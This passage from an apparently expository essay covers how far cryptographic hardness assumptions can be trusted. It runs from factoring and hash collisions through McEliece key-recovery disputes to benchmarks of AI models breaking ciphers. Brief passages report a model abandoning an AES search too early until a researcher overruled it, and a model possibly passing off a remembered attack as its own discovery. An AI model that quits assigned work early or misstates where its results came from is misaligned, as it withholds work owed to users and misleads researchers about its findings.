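The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. It looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder modulo N. For N = 1,649, two of the numbers it would try are 41 and 43:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32 = 2⁵
- 43² leaves a remainder of 200 = 2³ × 5²

Dividing 41² and 43² by N = 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400 = 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, N divides 114² − 80² = 34 × 194. The greatest common divisor of 34 and N is 17, and that of 194 and N is 97, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

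As in index calculus, the attacker keeps only the remainders that factor over a list of small primes, then solves a linear system to find a set of them whose product is a square. Sieving speeds up the search. If a prime p divides x² − N, it also divides (x + p)² − N, so the program can mark every p-th position instead of dividing each number. The remainders are not much larger than √N, which leads to a running time of L(1/2).

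The number field sieve, which grew out of a 1988 idea of John Pollard's, works with smaller numbers. The attacker picks a polynomial f and a whole number m such that N divides f(m), and calculates with numbers that contain a root of f, much as a + b√2 contains √2. Each pair of small whole numbers (a, b) then gives two numbers to factor, one ordinary and one involving the root. The attacker keeps the pairs for which both numbers factor over small primes, then chooses some of these pairs so that the ordinary numbers multiply to a square and so do the numbers involving the root. This lowers the running time to L(1/3).

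At 2,048 bits, this is the same drop as for discrete logarithms, from about 2^146 to 2^117. It is the largest drop for classical factoring since 1977, and the theory behind it existed by the early 1990s.

### Records and key sizes

In 1978 RSA's inventors recommended moduli of 200 digits. Researchers used the number field sieve to factor a 512-bit number in 1999, when keys of that size protected much online commerce, and a German team factored the 200-digit RSA-200 in May 2005. Researchers factored a 768-bit number in December 2009, using about 2,000 core-years of computing, and the 829-bit RSA-250 in February 2020, using about 2,700. RSA-250 was still the public record in 2025. Smaller keys had become cheap to break by 2015, when researchers factored 512-bit keys in about four hours each, for $75 of rented computing.

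Users answered with longer keys. They moved from 512 to 1,024 bits, and NIST made 2,048 bits the minimum for US government use from 2014. The problem has lasted, then, but the original sizes haven't. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning of December 2026 don't affect RSA either, according to Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*

An attack from September 2026 works on textbook RSA, the version that applies the private key to any number it receives, but leaves factoring as hard as before. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* explains that the attacker must first collect billions of results from the key's owner. After that, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 2^90 operations instead of 2^112. For a 1,024-bit key, Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* gives 1,380 CPU-years,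 compared with half a million to a million for factoring. Most software blocks the attack by formatting numbers in a fixed way before signing them, but Cloudflare's Privacy Pass and some hardware security modules do not. If the result survives peer review, it is a practical example of how breaking RSA can be easier than factoring.

### Ciphers without a trapdoor

Every improvement in factoring exploited the theory of whole numbers. Designers of shared-key ciphers try to avoid structure that attackers could exploit in this way. In each round, AES replaces every byte according to a fixed table, mixes the bytes together and adds part of the key. The table disrupts simple relations between input and output, and the mixing spreads each change across the whole block. The receiver has the same key as the sender and runs the rounds backwards, so the design needs no hidden shortcut. If an attack comes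 too close to breaking the cipher, designers can add rounds.

The 16 rounds of DES resisted cryptanalysis well. In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui found a DES key by collecting statistics on 2^43 (nearly nine trillion) known messages and their encryptions. That is far fewer than the 2^56 trials needed to test every key, but an eavesdropper hardly ever gets that many known messages under one key, so trying every key remained the practical attack. Diffie and Hellman had warned of this in 1977, estimating that a $20 million machine could find a key in about half a day. In 1998 a machine called Deep Crack, which cost less than $250,000, found one in 56 hours. Applying DES three times with different keys raised the security level to about 112 bits, and NIST allowed this for encrypting new data until the end of 2023.

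The best published attack on full AES-128, from 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, so the cipher has lost about two bits of security since it became a standard in 2001. Xakep's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) reports that an improved attack from July 2026 on seven of the cipher's ten rounds still needs about 2^105 chosen messages.

### How MD5 and SHA-1 gave warning

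No receiver has to invert a hash function, so its designer has even more freedom. But anyone can find a collision, two inputs with the same n-bit output, after about 2^(n/2) tries. Finding a collision therefore takes at most about 2^64 tries for MD5, which has a 128-bit output, and 2^80 for SHA-1, which has a 160-bit output.

Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. In 1993 two researchers found a collision in its inner function, the step it repeats for each piece of a file, but only by using two different starting values, which real software never does. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found one using a single starting value, though not the prescribed one, and cryptographers began to recommend other functions. Wang's team found collisions with the prescribed value in 2004. In 2008 another team used a collision to forge a certificate authority that browsers accepted.

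SHA-1, from 1995, followed a similar course. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues lowered the estimated number of steps needed to find a collision from 2^80 to 2^69. Users then had 12 years to switch before researchers at Google and CWI in Amsterdam published the first collision in 2017. It consisted of two different PDF files with the same hash and took about 2^63 steps to find.

MD5 no longer resists collision attacks, but finding an input that produces a given fingerprint is a different problem. The best known attack on that problem for MD5 still takes about 2^123 steps.

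SHA-2, which succeeded SHA-1 in 2001, has a similar overall construction. This worried NIST enough that in 2015 it standardised SHA-3, which works differently. So far the worry has proved unfounded. In 2024 researchers produced a collision for SHA-256, the most common version of SHA-2, reduced to 31 of its 64 steps. For the full function, nobody has published a collision attack substantially faster than the generic one, which takes about 2^128 hash computations against any 256-bit hash.

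### McEliece's hidden codes

A public-key scheme needs a trapdoor, and the scheme that Robert McEliece published in 1978 gets its trapdoor from error-correcting codes. Such a code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. A linear code does this by multiplying a k-bit message by a matrix of k rows and n columns, modulo 2. In McEliece's scheme, the sender multiplies the message by the receiver's public matrix and then deliberately flips t of the n resulting bits. An attacker faces noisy linear equations, as in LWE but modulo 2.

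The receiver can remove the errors because the matrix comes from a Goppa code. To make one, the receiver chooses n different elements α₁, …, αₙ of a field with 2^m elements, and a polynomial g of degree t that is not zero at any of them. A string of n bits belongs to the code if the sum of 1/(x − αᵢ) over all positions i that hold a 1 is zero modulo g.

When some bits are wrong, the fractions for the original codeword still cancel, leaving only those for the wrong positions. The receiver uses a fast method closely related to continued fractions to rewrite their sum as a single fraction whose denominator is zero exactly at the αᵢ of the wrong positions. Someone who doesn't know g and the αᵢ can't compute the sum. The public matrix describes the same code but is scrambled to hide both.

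Without the secret, the best approach for decades was to treat the public matrix as random. The attacker picks k of the n positions, hopes that none contains an error, solves for the message, and checks whether its encoding differs from the ciphertext in exactly t places. McEliece estimated that this would take 2^65 operations for his example, with n = 1,024 and t = 50. In 2008 Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters wrote software that could decrypt a message with these parameters in about a week on 200 computers. McEliece's example had lasted 30 years, slightly longer than RSA's 200-digit numbers.

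The modern version, Classic McEliece, keeps the scheme and uses longer codes. Generic decoding attacks on these codes have improved little. *Classic McEliece Security Considerations* (Josefsson, 2026) puts an attack on one recommended size at 2^275 operations with ideas from the 1980s and 2^257 with modern ones. The cr.yp.to blog (2025) makes this slow decline, rather than age or the number of papers, the main argument for the scheme. Public keys are large, at 261,120 bytes for the smallest size and more than a million for the recommended ones, but a ciphertext takes only 96 to 208 bytes.

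### The hidden curve

McEliece's scheme uses Goppa codes, which could be easy to attack even if random codes are hard to decode. The scheme is secure if random codes are hard to decode and nobody can tell a public key from a random matrix. A distinguisher, an algorithm that tells a public key from random data, refutes the second assumption but doesn't necessarily let anyone decrypt. RSA moduli are also easy to tell from random numbers, most of which have small factors, and this has never helped anyone break RSA.

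The structure that exposes McEliece keys is a curve. In the receiver's private description of the code, the entries for position i are 1/g(αᵢ), αᵢ/g(αᵢ), αᵢ²/g(αᵢ) and so on, so the positions correspond to points along one curve in a high-dimensional space. Writing the entries as bits and scrambling them disguises the curve but doesn't destroy it.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how an attacker can detect such a curve. Five points in general position determine one conic (an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola). The conic through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16) is y = x². A sixth point at (5, 25) also lies on this conic, which would almost never happen if the points were random.

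*The syzygy distinguisher* (Randriam, 2024) presented the first method that takes a subexponential number of operations and works at the sizes in use. It counts syzygies, which are relations among the equations that hold at all the points, and relations among those relations. At the smallest size, it would take an estimated 2^529 operations, far more than decrypting a message by generic decoding. *Distinguishing Goppa codes using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert and Wiemers, 2025) lowered the estimate to about 2^298, which was still too many to matter in practice.

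In August 2026, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for a distinguisher below that of generic decoding. The distinguisher works like the conic example. The attacker removes one column of the public matrix, computes all polynomials of a certain degree that vanish to high order at the other columns, and checks whether they also vanish at the removed one. Vanishing to high order means that certain derivatives are zero too, so each column gives several conditions instead of one. For a Goppa code the polynomials must pass the test, and for a random matrix they fail with constant probability. Repeating the test with different columns removed makes the answer almost certain.

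Ghoshal and colleagues prove, without heuristic assumptions, that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, n^(log n) is about 2^138 for the smallest code, with n = 3,488, so the attack doesn't need astronomically large inputs to be faster than generic decoding. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that their concrete estimates run from 2^114 operations for the smallest size to 2^124 for the largest, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for generic decoding. The attack would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of memory. Longer keys would be a poor defence, because the largest public key is five times as long as the smallest but raises the estimate by only ten bits.

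### Can anyone decrypt or recover keys?

Ghoshal and colleagues also describe a way to decrypt messages in quasi-polynomial time. The attacker adds the ciphertext to the public matrix as an extra row and repeats the test for every column. The researchers proved that columns without an error pass the test. They only hypothesize that columns with an error fail it, though all such columns failed in 1,769 of their 1,800 trials. They couldn't run the whole attack even on a small binary Goppa code, and they say the computation it needs is far beyond practical reach. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk given six days after the paper appeared, Saarinen (2026) calls the decryption claim a conjecture and reports finding no convincing evidence for or against it at real sizes.

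Two key-recovery attacks from June 2026 had been much slower. The attack in *A Heuristic Subexponential Attack on the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues, 2026) would take about 2^610 operations at the smallest size, and its subexponential running time is a conjecture. In *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing*, Hemmert (2026) conjectures that his attack takes about as much computation as the earlier distinguisher it builds on.

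The most serious claim came two weeks after the August paper, in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026). The attack uses the polynomials from a single run of the distinguisher to reconstruct a short piece of the hidden curve, and from that piece recovers the αᵢ and the rest of the private key. In the November version, Vedenev estimates that this takes 2^90 to 2^101 operations, not counting memory access. The attack relies on heuristic assumptions that certain systems contain enough independent equations, which Vedenev tested on small codes.

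Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, showed why many of the equations that the first version had treated as independent repeat information from others, and concluded that the attack would need more than 2^1,500 operations at the largest size. Vedenev revised the method in October and says the objection no longer applies. Saarinen's *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (2026) estimates that a related attack would need 2^127 to 2^145 operations, which is below the intended security level at every size. This estimate is also conditional, since it holds only if the attacker's tests single out the correct αᵢ.

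Solved challenges are weaker evidence than their names suggest. Vedenev recovered the keys of three challenges from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, including TII-253. Saarinen's *HOVER* (2026) reports solving TII-252 with another method in about six minutes on a laptop. But the number in each name is only the base-2 logarithm of the work needed to try every key. The challenges' codes also correct far fewer errors than Classic McEliece's codes would at the same length, which makes their structure easier to find.

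### The designers' reply

The designers, the Classic McEliece Team, had answered earlier papers in detail. Their *Notes on a recent claim that a mceliece348864 distinguisher* (2025) compared such work to a 2002 paper that called its algebraic attacks "an important threat for ciphers" such as AES, a threat that never materialised. Their reply to Briaud and colleagues, *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026), adds the example of a 1991 paper that claimed to break codes of length 1,024 in about 60 hours on a PC, but whose demonstration turned out to have used a code of length 63.

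That reply, from June 2026, makes two main points. The first is that the new attack is much slower than simpler ones. The software derives each private key from a 256-bit seed, so trying every seed would take 2^256 attempts, far fewer than the new attack's 2^610 operations. At the small size used in the paper's largest demonstration, generic decoding software from 2008 recovers a message in 0.17 seconds, whereas the new attack took 64,000 seconds. The second point is that the security of Classic McEliece never depended on its public keys looking random. It depends only on the assumption that nobody can recover a random message from its ciphertext.

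The August distinguisher undermines the argument about computational work, since it takes less work than generic decoding, but it doesn't affect the argument about assumptions. As of 16 August, Saarinen knew of no reply to the new paper from the Classic McEliece Team. The team had already said that a much faster algorithm for recovering keys or otherwise decrypting messages would change its analysis. Vedenev's attack would be such an algorithm if its assumptions hold at real sizes.

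The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted Classic McEliece in June 2026, two months before the distinguisher appeared. In October, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had recommended the scheme since 2020, advised against new deployments (Ivezic, 2026, *Classic McEliece*), although no practical attack exists.

The table gives the number of operations needed for the best published classical attacks. Elliptic curves have a question mark because the weakening Cook discusses is still a rumour.

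| Assumption | Year | Best attack then | Best attack now | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA moduli are hard to factor (2,048 bits) | 1977 | about 2^146 | 2^112 to 2^117 | Problem stands, original sizes factored |
| DES keys are hard to find | 1977 | 2^56 | 2^56, or 2^43 with as many known messages | Design held, key too short |
| McEliece messages are hard to recover (n = 6,688) | 1978 | 2^275 with 1980s ideas | 2^257, or far less if the heuristic attacks work | Disputed |
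| Elliptic-curve logarithms are hard (256 bits) | 1985 | 2^128 | 2^128 | No published break, weakening rumoured (?) |
| MD5 collisions are hard to find | 1992 | 2^64 | Less than a second on a PC | Total break |
| SHA-1 collisions are hard to find | 1995 | 2^80 | about 2^63 | Broken in practice |
| McEliece keys look random | by 2001 | None known at usual sizes | 2^114 to 2^124 | Refuted on paper, too costly to run |
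| AES-128 keys are hard to find | 2001 | 2^128 | about 2^126 | Full strength |
| SHA-256 collisions are hard to find | 2001 | 2^128 | about 2^128 | Full strength |

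## How much survival under attack proves

Nobody has proved any of these long-lived assumptions, so people trust them because attacks on them have failed. The argument has four premises:

1. Many able people have attacked the problem.
2. They would have found a feasible attack if one existed.
3. They would have published it.
4. Nobody has published one.

If all four are true, no feasible attack exists. But nobody can be certain that a search would have found an existing attack, so the argument yields a probability rather than a proof. Suppose a researcher initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a feasible attack exists. If the effort so far had a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing attack, its failure lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. If the effort had only a 30 per cent chance, the probability falls only to about 41 per cent. The number of failed attempts is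 therefore weak evidence unless one also knows how good they were.

### How often examined schemes fail

NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography is a useful test because all the submissions were opened to public attack at about the same time. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein counted how many had failed. He counts a submission as failed if its smallest proposed version turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, so his figures include weakenings as well as total breaks.

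| Group | Submissions | Known failures by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 36% |

A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round failed within the next five years. The ones NIST's experts selected as the most promising failed at a higher rate than the surviving schemes as a whole. One likely reason is that cryptanalysts concentrated on the schemes still in the competition. Bernstein, who has entered several schemes in the competition and often criticises NIST's choices, warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

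Other competitions had similar results. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) covers 183 candidates from four NIST competitions since 1997, leaving out nearly all the winners. It lists published attacks that are practical and fairly quick on 47 of them. NIST had eliminated all of these in the first or second round except SIKE, which reached the fourth.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in the post-quantum competition when Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in February 2022. That version's public key consists of 64 quadratic polynomials in 100 variables, over a field with 16 elements. The private key describes hidden subspaces, and all 64 polynomials are zero everywhere on the smallest one. An attacker who finds one nonzero vector in this subspace can easily recover the rest of the key.

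In Beullens's attack, the attacker picks a random vector and uses it to turn the 64 quadratic polynomials into 64 linear equations. With probability about 1/16, some nonzero vector in the hidden subspace satisfies all of them. Solving the linear equations leaves 36 unknowns instead of 100, which makes the original quadratic equations much easier to solve. If the quadratic equations have no suitable solution, the attacker tries another random vector. The whole attack takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

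Larger keys could have restored Rainbow's security, but they would have removed its advantage over an older and simpler scheme. NIST dropped Rainbow that July. Cryptographers had missed the attack for 17 years even though it mostly uses linear algebra, whereas the attack on SIKE relied on a theorem that few of them knew.

These failure rates don't apply directly to a particular scheme. ML-KEM was one of the first-round submissions, 48 per cent of which have failed, and one of the schemes NIST selected for the second round, 36 per cent of which have failed. It is also one of the winners of NIST's competitions since AES, none of which has suffered a practical break. The winners resemble ML-KEM most closely, but there are fewer than ten of them, and several have been standards for only a few years.

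A list of systems that have lasted since the 1970s suffers from survivorship bias. RSA, McEliece's scheme and Merkle–Hellman were all new in 1978, but the list omits Merkle–Hellman because it was broken, which makes early public-key cryptography look safer than it was. Survival can still be good evidence for each scheme on the list, provided people really did attack it.

### What a number of years is worth

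A simple rule uses only the age of something to estimate how much longer it will last. If it has lasted T years, the rule gives a probability of T/(T + t) that it will last at least t more years.

The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total lifetime L, so the fraction already past, T/L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Lasting more than another t years means L exceeds T + t, so T/L is less than T/(T + t). The probability of this is T/(T + t).

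RSA was 49 years old in 2026, so the rule gives it a probability of 49/59, or 83 per cent, of lasting another ten years. SIKE's underlying key exchange was 11 years old in July 2022, so the rule gave it 11/21, or 52 per cent. It lasted less than a month. One failure doesn't refute an estimate of 52 per cent, but the rule has other problems.

Years are a poor measure of effort. Passive attacks that used SIKE's extra points went back only to 2017, so a user who counted from then would have got 5/15, or 33 per cent. The rule also gives McEliece's scheme almost the same figure as RSA, although new attacks have called its record into question. And it implies that everything fails eventually, since T/(T + t) approaches zero as t grows, but if factoring is hard for classical computers, no classical attack will ever break it at large key sizes.

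One could apply the rule to effort instead of years. If researchers and AI systems spend as much effort attacking RSA in the next ten years as people spent in the past 49, its chance of surviving those ten years falls from 83 to 50 per cent. If they spend nine times as much, it falls to 10 per cent. But this assumes all effort is equally productive, and a thousand repetitions of a known approach may achieve less than one attempt with a new idea. RSA's survival therefore depends on whether the new attackers can find things that the old ones missed.

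### Testing AI systems on real schemes

Fluri and colleagues tried to measure this with 191 cryptographic algorithms, most of them from NIST competitions. Practical attacks were known for 49 of them. Of the other 142, four had known attacks that took too long to run in the main part of the test, and the rest had no published practical attack. Because these algorithms may be impossible to break at full strength, the researchers also made weaker versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five AI models they tested.

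Each model had two hours to read an algorithm's source code and write an attack program. A separate computer held the secret key and answered only requests a real attacker could make. To check an attack, the researchers ran the program again with fresh keys. A program that only had to answer a yes-or-no question needed to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which would happen by luck in about one in a thousand tests. Each model had two attempts, and one success was enough.

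| Model | Known practical attack (49) | No known practical attack, broken in any version (142) | Success rate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |

The last column overstates how good the models were at breaking designs. Together they broke 14 different schemes at full strength, but ten had errors in the published code and two had specifications that left out a necessary safeguard. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

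SpoC, a candidate for encryption on small devices, starts with the key in its internal state and scrambles that state with a publicly known permutation. Its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when both the message and its accompanying data are empty. An attacker can request the encryptions of an empty message and a one-block message, work out the whole internal state after a single scramble, and run the permutation backwards to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. Previously published attacks worked only on simplified versions, or on a smaller version with large amounts of data.

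KINDI, a lattice scheme submitted to the post-quantum competition in 2017, does not have the receiver recompute the sender's steps, a safeguard that SIKE used against dishonest senders. Its designers had published a proof that this check was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could lead to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key. An attacker can recover the private key by sending altered ciphertexts and observing how the receiver reacts.

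Both flaws had been open to inspection for years, but to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported either one. Either few people had looked closely, or those who did had missed them. The lack of a known practical break was therefore weak evidence that SpoC and KINDI were secure.

### Execution, memory and new ideas

More time mainly helped the models carry out attacks they had already identified. Given 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, including SIKE after 8.9 hours. It also broke 57 more versions of the other algorithms, but in about 49 of these, its two-hour run had already found the weakness. Its success rate against full-strength schemes rose to 15.6 per cent, again mostly because of faulty code.

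The models may have done well on old schemes partly because they remembered published attacks. The researchers prohibited searches for these attacks, but the models could have read about them in training. While working on one candidate, Mythos 5 wrote, "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". A model that follows an instruction to work from first principles may present a remembered attack as its own discovery.

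The researchers therefore included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data reportedly ended. In this test, an attacker tries to find a secret used repeatedly with different public starting values. The published attack needs 11 values and takes about 33 hours. None of the six models tested succeeded with 11 or 15 values. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25, using a shortcut absent from the published attack, but no model rediscovered that attack's main idea.

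The strongest models are therefore good at finding exposed weaknesses and turning them into working programs, but less reliable at inventing new methods. They have improved quickly, though. Of the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and its immediate successor broke 34.

### Seven rounds of AES

In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds that improves on one from 2013. The attack tests AI on a cipher that people have studied intensively. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) credits this attack and the one on HAWK to CryptanalysisBench, but Anthropic describes them as separate projects.

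The older attack prepares a large table that describes four rounds in the middle of the cipher. It then guesses some bytes of the key, uses them to remove the outer rounds, and checks whether the result matches an entry in the table. It has to repeat this lookup for each of the 256 possible values of one of these bytes.

The new attack avoids these repetitions by exploiting the fixed table that AES uses to replace bytes. The table is built from a simple algebraic operation, inversion in a field with 256 elements. Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the unknown key byte therefore changes the data in a very regular way. After the attacker inverts the values in the table, the key byte multiplies each of them by one constant and adds another.

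Some quantities stay the same under such a change. With ordinary numbers, for example, multiplying each of 1, 3 and 7 by 5 and then adding 2 gives 7, 17 and 37. The gaps between neighbouring numbers are 2 and 4 before the change and 10 and 20 after it, so their ratio is 1/2 both times. The attack uses a similar but more elaborate quantity, which the attacker can compare with the table without knowing the key byte.

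This cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but computing the fingerprint takes extra work. After further optimisation, the attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps instead of 2^99, making it about 200 to 800 times faster. It still needs 2^105 chosen messages, and transferring them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). A variant that balances time, data and memory lowers the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3.

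A long record of survival can discourage the attacks that would test it, since both people and AI systems may decide that another attempt is a waste of time. An AI model at first stopped searching for an attack on AES because it thought the cipher had been studied too well, writing that there was nothing easy to find and that "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas and rejected its suggestion of switching to another cipher. Three days later it had the main idea for its attack, and it spent a few more days developing the rest.

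Two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography spent nearly a month checking the attack, much longer than it took to find. They couldn't run the full attack, so they ran a complete version on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and checked part of the mathematics in Lean. For the real seven-round cipher, they recovered all 50 test keys in a test that skipped the two steps requiring too much computation to run. Outside experts had commented on a draft, but nobody had formally reviewed the paper when it appeared.

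A day after Anthropic's announcement, four academics submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same inversion. They call it surprising that nobody had examined this use of such a well-known property. Their paper contains several other new techniques, so they probably didn't write it in a day. People were probably close to finding the improvement without Anthropic's model. But the improvement had been there to find for 13 years, even though AES is among the most closely examined ciphers in the world.

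### Does AI make old survival worth less?

If an AI system can find in a week an attack that specialists missed for years, then specialists were less likely to find attacks than people assumed, and a scheme's long survival is weaker evidence of its security than it seemed.

AI models have so far improved most on human attacks against schemes that few people had examined. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, took about 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that its model found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The gains were smaller for schemes that people had studied more, at a factor of a few hundred for seven-round AES and less than ten for SHA-1. This suggests that human scrutiny had already found most of what these models could find in those schemes.

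This pattern comes from a small number of results, some of them preliminary, and Anthropic chose which to report. HAWK fits the pattern less well because experts had reviewed it for two years. Elliptic curves would be a serious exception if the unpublished discoveries behind the NSA's warning of December 2026 affect them as rumoured. AI would then have found a major weakness in a problem that mathematicians had attacked for four decades.

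AI could also make future survival stronger evidence that a scheme is secure. Companies can run the same model on hundreds of schemes, including those no specialist has time for, and record how much effort each attempt took. Tests on known weaknesses can indicate how likely the model is to find an unknown one. Mythos 5 failed to find seven of the 49 known breaks in two hours. If it were equally likely to miss an unknown attack, a failed search would lower a 50% probability that one exists to 12.5%.

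That calculation is too optimistic. People had already found the 49 breaks, the model may have remembered some of them, and attacks that remain unknown are probably harder to find. The early AES runs also show that a search can fail because the model gives up too soon. A failed search by AI is good evidence only if the model had enough time, tried very different approaches, and could find comparable weaknesses elsewhere. Failed searches also have to be published, because if companies announce only successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether a scheme has survived a thousand searches or none.

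The argument for less confidence applies now because it concerns evidence that people have already relied on, while the argument for more confidence depends on searches that are only beginning. The loss of confidence should be small for AES and SHA-2, since intense AI attacks have so far not broken the full versions. It is much larger for an obscure scheme whose main support is that nobody has broken it.

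### Attack claims that failed

Researchers can also disagree about whether anyone has published a working attack, because some published attacks are wrong. In March 2021 Claus Schnorr, a well-known German cryptographer, posted a paper claiming that his lattice method for factoring destroyed RSA. Léo Ducas implemented the method and found that it produced enough useful equations only with much larger lattices than Schnorr had claimed. Even so, in December 2022 a Chinese team combined Schnorr's method with a quantum algorithm and suggested that 372 qubits might be enough to break 2,048-bit RSA, but did not show that this would work at that size.

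Yilei Chen's paper of April 2024 caused more alarm among specialists. It claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, though not those used in NIST's standards. Within eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the same error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps. Chen acknowledged that he couldn't fix it.

Two more claims failed in 2026, one by Luo in May and one by Simon in July. Critics backed their refutation of Simon's quantum attack on lattices with a machine-checked proof, so readers didn't have to rely entirely on one expert's word against another's.

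Such cases are reassuring because a claimed attack on an important problem quickly attracts people who can check it. This also suggests that many researchers take such problems seriously. Mistaken claims of security can last much longer. Researchers found the error in Chen's attack in eight days, but the error in KINDI's security proof apparently went unnoticed for more than eight years. A flawed proof about a scheme that hardly anyone uses is easier to ignore than a claim that RSA is broken, which concerns everyone who uses RSA.

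AI may make errors in claimed attacks harder to correct, because a model can produce plausible claims faster than people can check them. Running an attack on real keys shows that it works, as with HAWK's smallest version. An attack that needs 2^90 steps, like the one claimed on seven-round AES, is too long to run, so people have to rely on proofs and partial experiments.

### Attacks that nobody publishes

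Anyone who treats survival as evidence of hardness also assumes that successful attackers announce their results. Academics usually do, because a good attack improves their reputation. Intelligence agencies have an incentive to keep attacks secret, since an attack is most useful while its targets still trust the system.

The history of public-key cryptography shows how long an agency can keep a major discovery to itself. James Ellis of the British agency GCHQ described the idea of public-key encryption in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a system very similar to RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and Malcolm Williamson found what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1974. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997. These discoveries were cryptographic methods rather than attacks, but readers of the open literature had no way to know about GCHQ's work.

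DES had an unannounced defence against differential cryptanalysis, which recovers keys by tracing how differences between messages affect their encryptions. The designers at IBM knew about this method by 1974 but, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret until academics published it in 1990. For about 16 years, other designers had no public warning of a powerful method that could break their ciphers.

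Even the historical record is incomplete. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) describes a secret NSA history that became public only after two organisations filed official requests for it, beginning in 2006. Parts of it are still classified. One of the requests concerned a 1977 letter in which an NSA employee warned that publishing cryptography research might violate export laws.

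The ciphers an agency uses for its own secrets give some indirect evidence of which ones it can't break. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for top-secret US government data, with keys of at least 192 bits. If it had known a practical attack, this would have been a great risk, because another country might have found the same attack. Such approval is better evidence than an agency's silence, but it doesn't cover ciphers that an agency recommends to others and avoids for its most sensitive data.

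AI companies may now face similar choices. Anthropic gave US government and industry partners advance copies of its July results, and asked how researchers should respond if a model finds an attack that works on systems in use. Publishing immediately would help attackers while users were still replacing the system, but a long delay would leave people who hadn't been told trusting a broken scheme. The NSA took a middle course in December, warning the public of the danger but withholding the mathematics. Outsiders could start replacing the affected systems, but they couldn't check which assumptions had failed or how badly.

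## What reductions and criteria for good assumptions add

Cryptographers have reasons to trust a hardness assumption besides the failure of attacks on it. A reduction can show that random keys are no weaker than the hardest instances, or that breaking a new scheme would also solve an older problem. Cryptographers also have criteria for the form an assumption should take, and they can combine schemes so that the result stays secure even if one assumption is false.

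### From the worst case to random instances

The first section showed that anyone who can solve random discrete logarithms in a group can solve any discrete logarithm in the same group, by multiplying the target by a random power of g and subtracting the random exponent afterwards. This randomisation takes almost no computation, and it also helps attackers. In a group with N elements, a table of √N random elements with known logarithms contains a random target with probability about 1/√N. An attacker who randomises the target about √N times can therefore expect about one match in the table, which gives another square-root attack.

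Regev gave LWE a worst-case-to-average-case reduction in 2005, but it starts from a different problem. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), the current version of the 2005 paper, considers equations in n unknowns modulo p, with errors of typical size αp. If αp exceeds 2√n, any efficient LWE algorithm yields an efficient quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest vector in every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n/α. For the parameters Regev chose for encryption, that factor is about n^1.5.

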